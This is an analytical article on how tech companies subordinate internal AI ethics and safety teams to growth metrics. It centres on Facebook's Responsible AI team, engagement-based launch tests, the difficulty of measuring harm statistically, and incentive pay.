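# When internal AI ethics teams are structurally subordinated to growth metrics

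## Safety and ethics teams in technology companies, and what ranks above them

An internal AI ethics team is a group of employees whose job is to find and reduce the harm that their own company's products do. The company usually judges those products by how many people use them, how often, how much revenue they bring in and how soon they ship. The team is structurally subordinated when its mandate, powers, budget or survival depends on not harming those numbers, whatever its members intend. Most of the documented cases come from social media, especially Facebook, whose parent company took the name Meta in 2021. The companies that build the most capable AI models now also have safety teams.

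### What the teams do

The oldest of these teams are called trust and safety teams. The auction site eBay used the phrase in 1999 for a programme to protect buyers and sellers who would never meet, and social networks, app stores and dating sites later adopted it. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), in *What We Do*, uses it for the teams that decide what content and behaviour a service allows. Most of the staff are not content moderators. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, interviewed 47 current and former professionals, many of whom wrote policy, investigated accounts or tested new products for flaws. One recalled the execution videos the Islamic State group posted around 2014. Users uploaded new copies faster than staff could remove them, so the team asked engineers for a tool to find every matching video and remove them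 all at once.

Meta and some similar firms call much of this "integrity" work, and their integrity teams deal with misinformation, hate speech, fraud and other abuse of the platform.

A responsible AI team examines its company's algorithms more than users' conduct. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who did this work at eight technology companies. The interviewees measured harms, audited models, wrote guidance for product teams, built tools to reduce problems and did red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). A typical task is to check whether a model works worse for some groups of users than for others. One engineer's company had hundreds of possible subgroups, too many to compare by eye, so the team looked for summary numbers such as the spread in performance between groups.

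Large companies may have several of these units. Facebook (2021) reported that it had a Responsible AI team inside its AI organisation, alongside a Privacy team and the Integrity teams that enforced its content rules. A separate Responsible Innovation team ran workshops and office hours where product teams could think through the risks of a new idea.

Frontier safety teams work at companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and research ways to keep models honest and under human control. Because much of this work happens before release, these teams face more pressure from release dates and competitors than from daily engagement figures. People in the older field of trust and safety have begun to ask how much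 of their experience carries over. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer (2025) discussed what trust and safety has to offer AI governance.

### Why companies founded so many of them

Before the early 2000s, almost no technology company had a dedicated content moderation team, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, and the first proactive efforts targeted nuisances such as bulk accounts for sending spam. Citron and Waldman (2026), in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, report that by the mid-2010s the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors working on trust and safety. Citron, a law professor, had advised many of these companies. Later scandals brought the field more money and a broader idea of what counted as harm.

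Disinformation spread throughout the 2016 American presidential election, and in 2017 critics accused Facebook and Twitter of speeding up the violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar by failing to curb hate speech. In the Columbia Journalism Review, Anika Navaroli, a former Twitter employee, dates the companies' investment in trust and safety to these events. Then in March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), an MIT Technology Review investigation, reports that users then deleted the app, employees left in protest, and the company's market value fell by more than $100 billion after its July earnings call. Within weeks of the Cambridge Analytica revelation, Facebook had a new group to study the social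 effects of its algorithms, the forerunner of its Responsible AI team.

Other companies took up responsible AI work at about the same time. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work. They started their search at 2018, which they took as the year when most technology companies began the work in earnest, though they did not count companies. Scandal was only part of the reason. Researchers had also shown that a widely discussed algorithm rated Black defendants as more likely to be rearrested than white defendants accused of the same offence. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, and many European practitioners trace their first contact with responsible AI to it.

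Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the Forces Shaping the Trust & Safety Industry* argues that most platforms now believe safety improves engagement and loyalty in the long run. This is clearly true of preventing fraud and spam, since customers leave a marketplace full of swindlers.

A team funded because of outside pressure is at risk when that pressure eases. Citron and Waldman report that companies have lately been firing trust and safety staff, and that the remaining work is turning into compliance paperwork. Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead or Just Evolving*, found a sense of crisis in the field and little agreement on what to do about it. The picture for responsible AI is more mixed. Deng and colleagues found that before about 2022, checks for unfair treatment were mostly improvised by individual enthusiasts. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated roles and standing procedures,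 and for some staff good documentation now counts towards their performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies, which span both periods, mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development.

### How a product company runs on numbers

Consumer internet companies can measure nearly everything their users do, and they organise themselves around the results. A growth metric is a number they use to judge a product's expansion, such as daily users, revenue or market share. Engagement, the most important measure in the Facebook cases, covers any recorded use of the product, including logging in, liking, commenting, sharing or just looking.

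One of Facebook's engagement metrics was L6/7, the fraction of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days. Monthly active users, by comparison, counts anyone who has logged in at least once in the past 30 days. Someone who logs in only on Sundays is a monthly active user but doesn't count toward L6/7. L6/7 therefore tracks habit, and a team that wants to raise it has to bring people back almost every day. Hao reports that Facebook's teams tried to raise it by experimenting with the content and frequency of notifications, and later by using machine learning to tailor each person's news feed. L6/7 also doesn't measure why people return, so a user who logs in six days running to argue with strangers counts the same as one who logs in to see family photos.

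Numbers like this one reach individual engineers by several routes, the first of which is their team's goals. Product teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews worked to targets covering two weeks to three months, which made it hard to account for a harm that might occur next year. One interviewee said that the case for ethics work could not compete with a promise to "contribute 20% to our main goal metric by the end of Q3".

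Dashboards and alerts remind staff of the goal between reviews. Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for Facebook's news feed from 2016 to 2018, said that his engineers received notifications every few days when likes or comments were down. They then worked out why and whether any model needed retraining.

New features and models go through A/B tests, experiments that give a random share of users a changed product and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. As Gade described Facebook's process to Hao, a team trained a new model, tried it on a small subset of users and looked at likes, comments and shares. If engagement fell too much, the team discarded the model. Otherwise it went live, and monitoring continued.

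Small differences matter on a large service. Suppose a service has a billion users, and 50.0 per cent of people with the old feed meet L6/7, against 49.8 per cent of those with a calmer one. Two million fewer people would come back almost daily with the calmer feed. The calmer feed's benefit, perhaps fewer people taken in by a hoax, shows up beside that loss only if somebody has built a measure for it. Ahlawat and colleagues describe companies where ethics teams have done this, and the A/B testing platform automatically shows fairness metrics next to the business metrics.

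Many companies also hold launch reviews before a release. A product team may have to pass separate checks for privacy, security and accessibility, and at some companies a responsible AI review as well. Reviewers read the team's documents, require some fixes before launch and defer others to a later version.

Performance reviews tie employees' pay to the company's goals. Hao reports that reviews and pay at Facebook depended on completing projects successfully, and that employees soon learned to drop projects that met resistance from above.

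These devices have legitimate uses. They let a company with thousands of engineers make decisions without a meeting for each one, and they show when users ignore a feature that executives love. They suit safety teams less well because a safety team's best work is preventing harm, and harm that didn't happen is hard to measure.

### Subordination, bad faith and ordinary trade-offs

A company can subordinate its safety team without anyone there intending harm. Among the trust and safety staff whom Shulruff and Menking interviewed, protecting users was by far the most common motive. Product managers may mean equally well. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), an interview study, some had done nothing about responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. One assumed his colleagues must already have given their approval, because a launch involved so many teams and so much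 bureaucracy. Some ethics staff even endorse their own lack of power. A scientist who was frustrated when product teams cut corners for speed still told Ahlawat and colleagues that product managers were the right people to decide.

A company can also, in principle, act in bad faith without subordinating its ethics team. It might create the team purely for publicity, and a regulator might then require it to act on what the team reports. A company's motives are therefore separate from its structure, which is easier to observe.

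Subordination is harder to distinguish from an ordinary trade-off. Growth is a legitimate aim, since it can mean that more people get something they value, and it funds the safety team. If that team blocked every risk, the company would ship nothing. The Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) lists "Growth vs. Safety" among the field's standing trade-offs, alongside efficiency versus accuracy and protecting rights versus mitigating harm. A shortage of safety staff or resources doesn't prove subordination either. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups struggle more than large companies to support responsible AI work, and a firm with six months of cash left will be short of staff everywhere.

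One lost argument is weak evidence that an ethics team is subordinated to growth. In an ordinary trade-off, somebody weighs the harm against the effect on growth in each case, and safety sometimes wins even though growth suffers. Under subordination, a rule or an incentive has settled the result before anyone looks at the harm. The revealing cases are those in which safety and growth conflict. When a team removes spam that was driving users away, it serves both aims, so its success isn't evidence of which ranks higher.

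Six signs of subordination can be observed in documents, in testimony or in a company's own announcements:

1. The team's mandate, meaning the problems it has the authority and staff to work on, avoids the core product. It may study many things, but not the system that produces the growth.
2. Every change must pass a growth test. A safety measure goes through the same A/B test as a new feature, and managers drop it if engagement falls too far.
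3. Executives cap the revenue that safety may cost. Such a cap is a guardrail, a limit on how far one measured quantity may worsen while the company pursues another.
4. The team gives advice and somebody else decides. It lacks stop authority, the power to halt a launch, a training run or a running system.
5. The company controls what the team may study and publish, and what its members may say in public.
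6. The company dissolves the team, or scatters its staff among product groups, when it gets in the way. OpenAI's disbanded safety teams have made this the most familiar sign at the frontier labs, though the reasons for each closure need separate proof.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Company lawyers also advise more than they decide, and reorganisations close growth teams too. The signs are stronger evidence that a team is subordinated to growth when several occur together, and when they appear just when safety would have required the company to give something up.

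### What kinds of evidence exist

Journalists who talk to insiders have produced the fullest accounts. Hao interviewed Facebook's executives as well as current and former employees, many of whom asked for anonymity because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or feared retaliation. The main weakness of such reporting is that readers cannot check the claims of unnamed sources, who may have grievances. Facebook disputed several of Hao's conclusions, including her explanation of why the company worked on bias in AI.

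Leaked files and court exhibits show what employees wrote at the time, often without expecting the public to read it. But leakers and litigants choose which pages the public sees, and a slide or an email may describe a proposal that nobody adopted.

Academic interviews cover more companies and ask everyone similar questions. Of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. The main weakness of interviews is that they rely on small groups of volunteers describing their own work, and no one observes the decisions. The samples are also skewed. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia, and 45 of Shulruff and Menking's 47 interviewees still worked in the technology sector, so people who had left in disgust are barely represented. Five of the nine researchers who wrote the review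 work at Microsoft.

Outsiders can hold a company to its public statements. Facebook's account of 2021 is detailed and includes a plan to attach model cards, a standard form of documentation, to every Instagram model by the end of 2022. However, companies choose what to describe in these statements. Facebook's account covers tools, reviews and intentions at length but includes no example of a launch that a review had stopped.

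## How Facebook's Responsible AI team was given fairness and not misinformation

In April 2018 Facebook set up a team to study how its algorithms affected society. Within six months the team's top priority was AI bias, meaning models that work worse for some groups of users than for others, or that hold different groups to different standards. The team never had a mandate to change how Facebook ranked and recommended posts, although much of the criticism of the company was about that. Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from Hao's nine-month investigation.

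### A vague directive and five people

Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start the team just after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The directive, which Hao calls "a little vague", was to examine the societal impact of the company's algorithms. Quiñonero had joined in 2012 to improve ad targeting, and later built the software platform that more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers were using to work with machine-learning models by mid-2016. He was now free to choose which questions about AI and society to work on.

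The group's five members came from different parts of the company and named it the Society and AI Lab, or SAIL. Isabel Kloumann, a research scientist in the group, brought an early version of a tool for measuring bias in models. A former leader in Facebook's AI organisation recalled a more ambitious proposal to reduce polarisation by using software to identify comments that expressed extreme views. Facebook would hide these comments by default, and users could click to reveal them.

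SAIL's members planned to begin by writing guidelines for product teams. They hoped the lab would eventually evaluate AI projects and have the authority to stop those that broke the guidelines. But former employees told Hao it was hard to win support or money for work that did not directly improve growth, and some of SAIL's ideas would have reduced growth. The lab received few resources, and many of its ideas stayed academic. This account does not show an executive vetoing the comment proposal, so it is better evidence of neglect than of suppression.

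### The meeting with Zuckerberg

In late August 2018, before the American midterm elections, President Trump and other Republicans increasingly accused Facebook, Twitter and Google of suppressing conservative views, with Trump using the hashtag #StopTheBias. Hao reports that the charge was later debunked, but at the time Republicans controlled the government and could regulate Facebook.

On 20 September, three weeks after Trump's tweet, Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since SAIL's founding. He wanted to know what Quiñonero had learned about AI bias and how to remove it from the models that moderated content. By the end of the meeting, AI bias was Quiñonero's top priority. His team then received more money and grew. Rachad Alao, who became the team's engineering director in April 2019, said that leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding the work. In 2020 SAIL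 merged with a group working on data privacy to form the Responsible AI team.

Zuckerberg's reason for calling the meeting is less certain. In the Earwolf podcast interview *Why Facebook Refuses to Fix the Misinformation Crisis It Created* (2021), Hao acknowledged that Facebook had never confirmed that he asked about anti-conservative bias at the meeting. She inferred it from the timing. She also thought the team had its own motives, since a tool that could test a model for political bias could also test it for racial or gender bias.

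### Why fairness was the safer mandate

Work on bias gave Facebook a possible answer to the Republicans, because the company could measure its moderation models and show that they were fair. The work also prepared Facebook for regulation. Schroepfer expected Congress to pass laws against algorithmic discrimination soon, and Hao pointed out on the podcast that the team's three subjects, fairness, privacy and transparency, were also themes of European regulation.

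Bias work rarely threatened the product, either. *Fairness On The Ground*, a 2021 paper by the team's own researchers (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues), reviewed the fairness measures that companies had put into use and found that the most successful ones mostly added better training data. IBM, for instance, retrained a system that classified faces by gender and reportedly cut its error rate for dark-skinned women almost tenfold. A company that cared only about efficiency might have made the same change. Some fairness measures do reduce engagement. In a Weights & Biases podcast interview, *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*, Quiñonero gave the example of a music or film service that promotes lesser-known artists and must then consider how much less people will listen or watch.

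Limiting misinformation through the ranking system would have been much harder to reconcile with growth. In November 2018 Zuckerberg published a chart showing that posts drew more engagement the closer they came to breaking Facebook's rules. His remedy was to train more models to detect this "borderline" content and rank it lower in the news feed. The ranking models would still maximise engagement, so a harmful post that the detectors missed could spread widely.

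Hao and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, disagreed about how much the models would miss. Hao argued that a model trained to recognise Holocaust denial cannot immediately spot denial of the Rohingya genocide, because it needs thousands or even millions of examples of the new material. LeCun wrote in tweets quoted in The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021) that the company had since built systems that could detect hate speech in any language without much training data.

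A bias test would not reveal the problem with ranking, because it compares groups with each other. A recommendation model passes if it steers every group of users towards extremist content at the same rate. Ellery Roberts Biddle of the non-profit Ranking Digital Rights asked Hao, "If everyone gets the recommendation, does that mean it was fair?" In 2016 a Facebook researcher had found that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64 per cent of the times users joined extremist groups.

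Bakalar and colleagues were aware of this limit. They separated fairness into three levels. At the product level, a company asks whether a product's goals treat people fairly; at the policy level, whether its rules do; and at the implementation level, whether models and human reviewers apply those rules as intended. Whether a news feed should maximise engagement is a product-level question. They wrote that answering it might require "a fundamental reimagination" of the product's goals, with product leaders reallocating significant resources. All the measurements in their paper are at the implementation level.

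### Who was supposed to change the ranking

Facebook's press staff gave Hao what they described as a full list of the company's other initiatives on misinformation, hate speech and polarisation. She concluded that no team, including Responsible AI, had a mandate to limit misinformation by working on the recommendation systems.

A spokesperson replied that no single team handled the effect of ranking on misinformation, and that groups with the relevant expertise dealt with it in their own parts of the platform. Yet Schroepfer had earlier told Hao that when a problem was important, urgent and poorly defined, the company's "best practice" was to create a dedicated team, and that the central team was still needed after product teams took on more of the work. A company may centralise one problem and distribute another, but misinformation in ranking seems to fit Schroepfer's description at least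 as well as bias does, and Facebook did not explain why only bias got the dedicated team.

Facebook had people working on misinformation. Its applied research group built detectors, its integrity teams enforced the content rules, and Zuckerberg's plan for borderline posts would reduce the spread of some of them. But Hao could not find a team responsible for changing the recommendation systems that spread whatever the detectors missed. Her evidence is a list from a press office, which might omit work scattered among product groups.

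A month after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, she asked Quiñonero why his team had not looked at changing the ranking models. He said this was other teams' job, and that it was "not feasible" for his own to study everything.

### What Fairness Flow measured

Kloumann's tool became Fairness Flow, the team's best-known product, which Facebook announced in May 2018. According to Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias*, Fairness Flow was first tested on the algorithm that matched job seekers with employers. The test examined the quality of recommendations for men, women, and people over and under 40. Facebook did not say whether it had found any bias.

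An engineer who uses Fairness Flow supplies a model's predictions, the correct answers, and the group each example belongs to, such as an age band. The software calculates the model's performance for each group. It can show, for instance, that a spam filter overestimates how likely one group's posts are to be spam. It can also check the people who label the training data by comparing their decisions with those of experts. This check uses signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to separate errors that occur because one group's posts are harder to judge from errors that occur because the labellers apply a different standard to them.

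The engineer must still decide what counts as fair. Fairness Flow offered four definitions, and Hao describes two. A speech-recognition model might have to understand every accent equally well, or only reach a minimum accuracy for each. A model that understands one accent 95 per cent of the time and another 88 per cent would pass a minimum of 85 per cent but fail the test of equality. Quiñonero told Weights & Biases about another possibility, equity, under which a company gives extra protection to groups that have suffered more in the past. He thought engineers should raise such questions and leave the answers to others, because the choice is political.

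Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021) described the tool as "currently optional", though encouraged, and left the choice of measurement to product teams. Facebook said that Fairness Flow could not analyse every type of model, and that the company wanted better tools and processes before it made fairness assessments compulsory. By June 2021, it was starting to include fairness in the goals of product teams within its AI organisation, and it aimed eventually to do the same across the company. Employees' pay still depended on engagement and growth, as Hao reported, and no one enforced the guidance on which definition of fairness to use.

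Outside researchers were unimpressed. Os Keyes of the University of Washington told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that Facebook's message amounted to "we don't even make everyone do the thing". Mike Cook of Queen Mary University of London objected that the tool only confirmed that a model agreed with its data, even if the data was bad. Cook's objection is a little unfair, since Fairness Flow can also test the labels, but the reliability of that test depends on the experts whose judgement it treats as the truth.

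### The policy team's opposite rule

While the Responsible AI team was writing guidance, another part of Facebook was already using the word "fairness" to mean something else. Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy and the company's most senior Republican, ran the team that handled political risk. His concern about the treatment of conservatives predated SAIL. After the 2016 election, Facebook found dozens of pages that had spread false news. Nearly all were based overseas and run for money, and they clearly leaned to the right. Anchorage Daily News' *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (2020) quotes Kaplan's objection from that December: "We can't remove all of it because it will disproportionately affect conservatives".

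His team also reviewed the models that detected misinformation. Every Facebook profile had about 200 "traits", such as political leaning or level of education, which the user had supplied or a model had estimated. A former researcher told Hao that the policy team used these traits to assemble groups of users with largely conservative interests and then analysed how moderation decisions would affect their posts. If a model affected conservatives more than liberals, the team blocked its launch and demanded a change.

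The Responsible AI team's documentation for Fairness Flow gave the opposite advice. In its case study on misinformation and political ideology, a fair model flags a greater share of content from whichever group, conservatives or liberals, posts more of the misinformation.

Bakalar and colleagues explain this advice by comparing the harm done by two mistakes. Removing a post that follows the rules does one unit of harm, and leaving up a post that breaks them does *c* units. If *p* is the probability that a post breaks the rules, the expected harm is 1 − *p* for removing it and *c* × *p* for leaving it up. Removal is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). If a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a missed violation, *c* is 0.1, and the platform should remove a post only when it is at least about 91 per cent sure that the post breaks the rules.

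The formula does not include how often a group breaks the rules. As long as each kind of mistake does the same harm whoever it affects, one threshold applies to everybody, and a group that breaks the rules more often will lose more posts. Bakalar and colleagues therefore reject removing an equal fraction of posts from every group.

An invented example shows what the policy team's rule can do. Groups A and B each publish 1,000 posts, and 100 of A's and 50 of B's are false. A detector catches 80 per cent of the false posts and, for simplicity, never flags a true one. The policy team then insists that both groups receive the same number of flags, and the engineers comply by flagging fewer of A's posts.

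| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| False posts | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| False posts caught by the original detector | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| False posts caught with equal flags | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The detector now catches a third fewer false posts. To get this result, the engineers have to require more certainty before the detector flags a post from group A, so it may flag a claim in group B but not the same claim in group A. They could instead raise the number of flags in B to 80, but B has only 50 false posts, so at least 30 of the flagged posts would be true.

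The loss grows as the misinformation becomes more one-sided. If B had published only five false posts, the original detector would have caught 84 in total, and the equal-flags version would have caught eight.

The former researcher described a similar case involving a model that detected medical misinformation. It had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, but the policy team refused to let it launch until it affected conservatives and liberals alike. "There's no point, then," the researcher told Hao, because a model changed in that way would have no effect on the actual problem. This happened before the Covid-19 pandemic, and Hao told Hickey in *Karen Hao on Facebook's AI crisis* that the researcher believed Facebook could quickly have adapted the model to detect false claims about Covid vaccines. Hao also told Earwolf that the group building such models struggled to keep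 its staff because so much of their work went unused.

The policy team may have had reason to worry about biased labels. If the people who labelled the training data were harsher on conservative posts, the detector would learn their bias, and a gap in flags could be the first sign of it. But the remedy for biased labels is to check and correct them. Requiring equal flags would hide any such bias, and if the labels were fair, it would leave some misinformation unflagged.

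### Facebook's reply and the article's corrections

Facebook denied that it had worked on bias to protect growth or to get ahead of regulation. A spokesperson told Hao that the company had founded the team because "it was the right thing to do". A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any pattern of blocking safety measures. He said that similar cases reported by the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times were individual instances that had been mischaracterised. He declined to comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models.

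After publication, Schroepfer called the article's core narrative incorrect, although VentureBeat noted that he did not dispute its facts. LeCun tweeted that the piece was "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent". Hao and her editor reviewed his claims and found no factual error.

MIT Technology Review made a significant correction to its article, which had wrongly suggested that Kaplan used Fairness Flow. According to the corrected version, members of his team invoked fairness to request that misinformation models be retrained, in ways that contradicted the Responsible AI team's guidelines. Many of these incidents happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow. The Responsible AI team therefore did not supply the tool that blocked the misinformation detectors, and its written guidelines advised against blocking them.

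On 31 March 2021, less than three weeks after the investigation appeared, Facebook published its long description of Fairness Flow. VentureBeat took this as a rebuttal of Hao's charge that the team was "essentially irrelevant" to misinformation, extremism and polarisation. The post mentions misinformation and polarisation among the company's responsibilities and presents fairness as one area among several, but it does not identify a team with a mandate to change ranking. *Fairness On The Ground* came out on the same day as Hao's article but was not a rebuttal. In a tweet quoted by The Next Web, Hao said Facebook had sent her a draft, hoping she would include it, and had timed the paper to complement her story.

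### What the work on bias achieved

A better defence of the team is that bias was a serious problem in its own right. Facebook was running thousands of models and had measured almost none for bias. A few months after Zuckerberg's meeting with Quiñonero, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused the company of illegal discrimination. The department alleged that Facebook's algorithms inferred characteristics such as race from users' data and used them to decide who saw housing advertisements.

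The case eventually changed the advertising system. As part of a settlement with the Department of Justice, Meta designed the Variance Reduction System (Meta, 2023), which regularly compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with the larger audience that the advertiser selected. If the two differ widely in age, gender or estimated race, the system adjusts delivery to narrow the gap. It uses group totals and does not receive any individual's race, age or gender. Meta planned to extend it to advertisements for jobs and credit. People looking for a home benefit whatever the company's motives, but the settlement suggests that the law influenced the change more than persuasion by an internal team did.

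Fairness work also helped against misinformation in at least one case. Before an Indian election with almost a billion eligible voters, Facebook could not hire enough people to review all the relevant posts. Quiñonero told Weights & Biases that the company used models to find posts about political and social issues and send them to reviewers first. If a model overestimated the share of such posts in one language and underestimated it in another, speakers of the second language would get too little protection.

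The team therefore checked whether a score meant the same thing everywhere. About 60 per cent of posts that scored 0.6 should need review, whatever their language. Facebook did not hold data on caste or religion, so the team compared regions and roughly 15 major languages. This example suggests that the team's work had some relevance to misinformation, but it affected which posts human reviewers saw and did not change the models that chose posts for users.

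### Did Facebook choose bias to protect growth?

Hao concludes that the team ended up working on bias because that work protected growth. Other explanations each account for some of the evidence.

Academic fashion is one reason the team was given fairness. In 2018 many AI researchers were studying bias, and Quiñonero was reading their work. Facebook had announced Fairness Flow more than four months before he met Zuckerberg, so the company's interest cannot have begun with that meeting. But fashion does not explain when the money came. SAIL had Kloumann's tool from the start, and the tool languished until Zuckerberg took an interest.

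Legal exposure explains the choice of subject better. Housing discrimination was already illegal, and Schroepfer expected more laws. Hao agrees that regulation mattered. In a tweet reported by VentureBeat, she said Facebook had only ever moved because of external regulation or in anticipation of it. She treats this as part of the growth motive, since regulation might slow growth. But almost any effort to obey the law would then count as protecting growth, and it is hard to imagine evidence against her view. A company can also fund such work simply because it doesn't want to lose in court.

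Facebook said that many teams shared the work. A large firm can reasonably leave the news feed to teams other than its fairness specialists, but that would fully explain the arrangement only if another team had the mandate to change ranking. The other teams' new models had to pass a test of their effect on engagement, and a task force that had proposed changes to reduce polarisation, some of them admittedly "antigrowth", had already disbanded.

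The pursuit of growth therefore better explains why Facebook left misinformation out of the team's mandate than why it included fairness. The company had good legal and scientific reasons to work on bias, and might well have done so without pressure from Republicans. Those reasons do not explain why, three years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, it could not point to a team responsible for changing its recommendation systems to limit misinformation.

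## How product experiments and pay screen out safety changes

A safety team with a broad mandate still has to get its changes launched. Hao reports that at Facebook, a model for catching rule-breaking posts went through the same engagement test as a model for ranking the news feed.

### The launch rule

Under that test, a team discards a new model if engagement falls too far among a small sample of users. Otherwise all users get it.

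As a formula, the rule is:

launch only if Δg ≥ −t

Here Δg is the change in the growth metric and t is the largest loss that managers will tolerate. A company that wanted to weigh harm against growth could use a different rule:

launch if Δg + λh > 0

The new terms are h, the amount of harm the change avoids, and λ (lambda), the growth the company would give up to avoid one unit of harm. The first rule does not include h, so the harm a change avoids has no effect on the decision under that rule.

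Invented figures show how far the two rules can differ. Suppose managers tolerate a loss of 0.1 per cent under the first rule, and under the second would give up 0.1 per cent of engagement to prevent a million harmful incidents a day.

| Change | Engagement | Harmful incidents per day | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned menu | −0.05% | No change | Launch | Reject |
| Limit on resharing | −0.3% | 5 million fewer | Reject | Launch |
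| Spam filter | +0.1% | 2 million fewer | Launch | Launch |
| Autoplaying video | +0.2% | 4 million more | Launch | Reject |

If the limit on resharing prevented 50 million incidents a day, the first rule would still reject it.

Managers have a reason to keep t small, because ten changes that each lower engagement by 0.1 per cent lower it by about 1 per cent together. They also have a reason to avoid the second rule, because somebody would have to choose λ and so write down how much engagement a harmed user is worth. Few executives would want that number to come out in court. Under the first rule nobody has to choose λ, but the rule in effect sets it at zero for any change that lowers engagement by more than t.

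The formula simplifies what companies do. In Hao's description, teams discard a model that reduces engagement "too much", which leaves room for discretion. Facebook also had other checks. Meta (2021) told senators in writing that many proposed changes went through an Integrity Review before launch. Such a review can stop the autoplaying video in the table, but it doesn't help the limit on resharing, which fails because it reduces growth.

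Meta also set numerical limits on damage to safety. *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by six school districts that are suing the company, cites a technical document on changes to the ranking algorithm. A change could worsen safety by up to 0.1 per cent for the general population and 0.24 per cent for teenagers. The districts call this shocking, and it does look backwards. The wider limit for teenagers may have an innocent explanation, because results for a smaller group are noisier. Other things being equal, a limit 2.4 times as wide would suit a group about a sixth of the size. The brief, which is meant to persuade a judge to let a jury hear the case, does not discuss that possibility, and it quotes Meta's documents in fragments.

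### Why growth is easier to detect than harm

An A/B test has to separate the effect of a change from chance differences between two groups of people. A common rule of thumb gives the number of users, n, that each group needs:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

In this formula, p is the share of users who take an action or suffer a harm, and δ is the smallest difference in that share that the company wants to detect. The 16 reflects the conventional standards that a test should detect a real difference of size δ 80 per cent of the time and, when there is no difference, report one only 5 per cent of the time.

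Suppose half of all users open an app on a given day, and the company wants to detect a relative fall of 1 per cent, from 50 per cent to 49.5. Then δ is 0.005 and each group needs about 160,000 people. For a harm that affects one user in 1,000, a relative change of 1 per cent is one person in 100,000. Each group then needs about 160 million people, and the two together would be nearly as large as the population of the United States.

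With only 160,000 people in each group, the company should expect about 160 cases of the harm in the group that keeps the old product. It could reliably detect only a change of about a third or more. A safety measure that cut the harm by a fifth would lead to about 32 fewer cases in the other group, and more often than not that difference would not be statistically significant. If the same measure reduced daily use by 1 per cent, the test would probably detect the drop.

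Underreporting makes the problem worse. According to testimony in the districts' brief, only 1 per cent of people who had a bad experience on Instagram finished reporting it. If a company counted the one-in-1,000 harm through reports alone, and 1 per cent of victims reported it, each group in the experiment would need about 16 billion people, roughly twice the world's population.

But some harms are common enough for an experiment to detect a change. In a 2021 Meta survey, 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days. About 11,000 survey answers from each group would be enough to detect a one-tenth fall in that rate. Meta had enough users for that, although one employee complained that survey measures "don't have a level playing ground with behavioral metrics like sessions".

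Timing also favours growth, since a drop in use can appear within days, while many harms and some of the business benefits of safety can take much longer to build up. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from the states' case against Meta, cites a 2023 Instagram presentation on teenagers who struggled to control their use. Those who said the app interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a measure against compulsive use might reduce engagement within two weeks but help keep customers into the second year, in which case a two-week test would measure only the loss.

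### How pay moves effort towards the measured task

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The employee earns a fixed salary plus a bonus that rises with measured output. The employee chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort on one makes the others more tiring or leaves less time for them.

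Suppose an engineer is content to work 40 hours a week and does not mind how she divides them between growth and safety. Her employer values both but can measure only growth. On a flat salary, she has no reason to neglect either. If the employer adds even a small bonus for growth, every hour she spends on safety reduces her pay, so she moves all 40 hours to growth. In the general model, she may move only some of her hours, depending on how strongly the tasks compete for her effort. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who needs both tasks done may do better to pay a flat salary than to reward the measurable one. The standard example is teachers, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking when their pay depends on test scores.

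Hao's account of Facebook fits the model. A former AI researcher who joined in 2018 told her his team had found that users who tended to post or engage with melancholy content could easily slide into ever more negative material. The team proposed that the ranking models stop maximising engagement alone for these users. He said that leaders hesitated over anything that reduced engagement, and that employees whose pay depended on completing projects learned to drop those that met pushback. A Facebook spokesperson could not find documentation of the proposal.

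Leaders did push another mental health project, which tried to predict whether someone was about to attempt suicide on a live video. It analysed viewers' comments and alerted trained reviewers, who could call the emergency services. It required no change to ranking and had a negligible effect on engagement. The researcher dismissed it as "more of a PR stunt" because such a short stretch of video provided too little information. Facebook disagreed and said the team had identified users at risk and increased the number of wellness checks, but it did not publish the model's accuracy.

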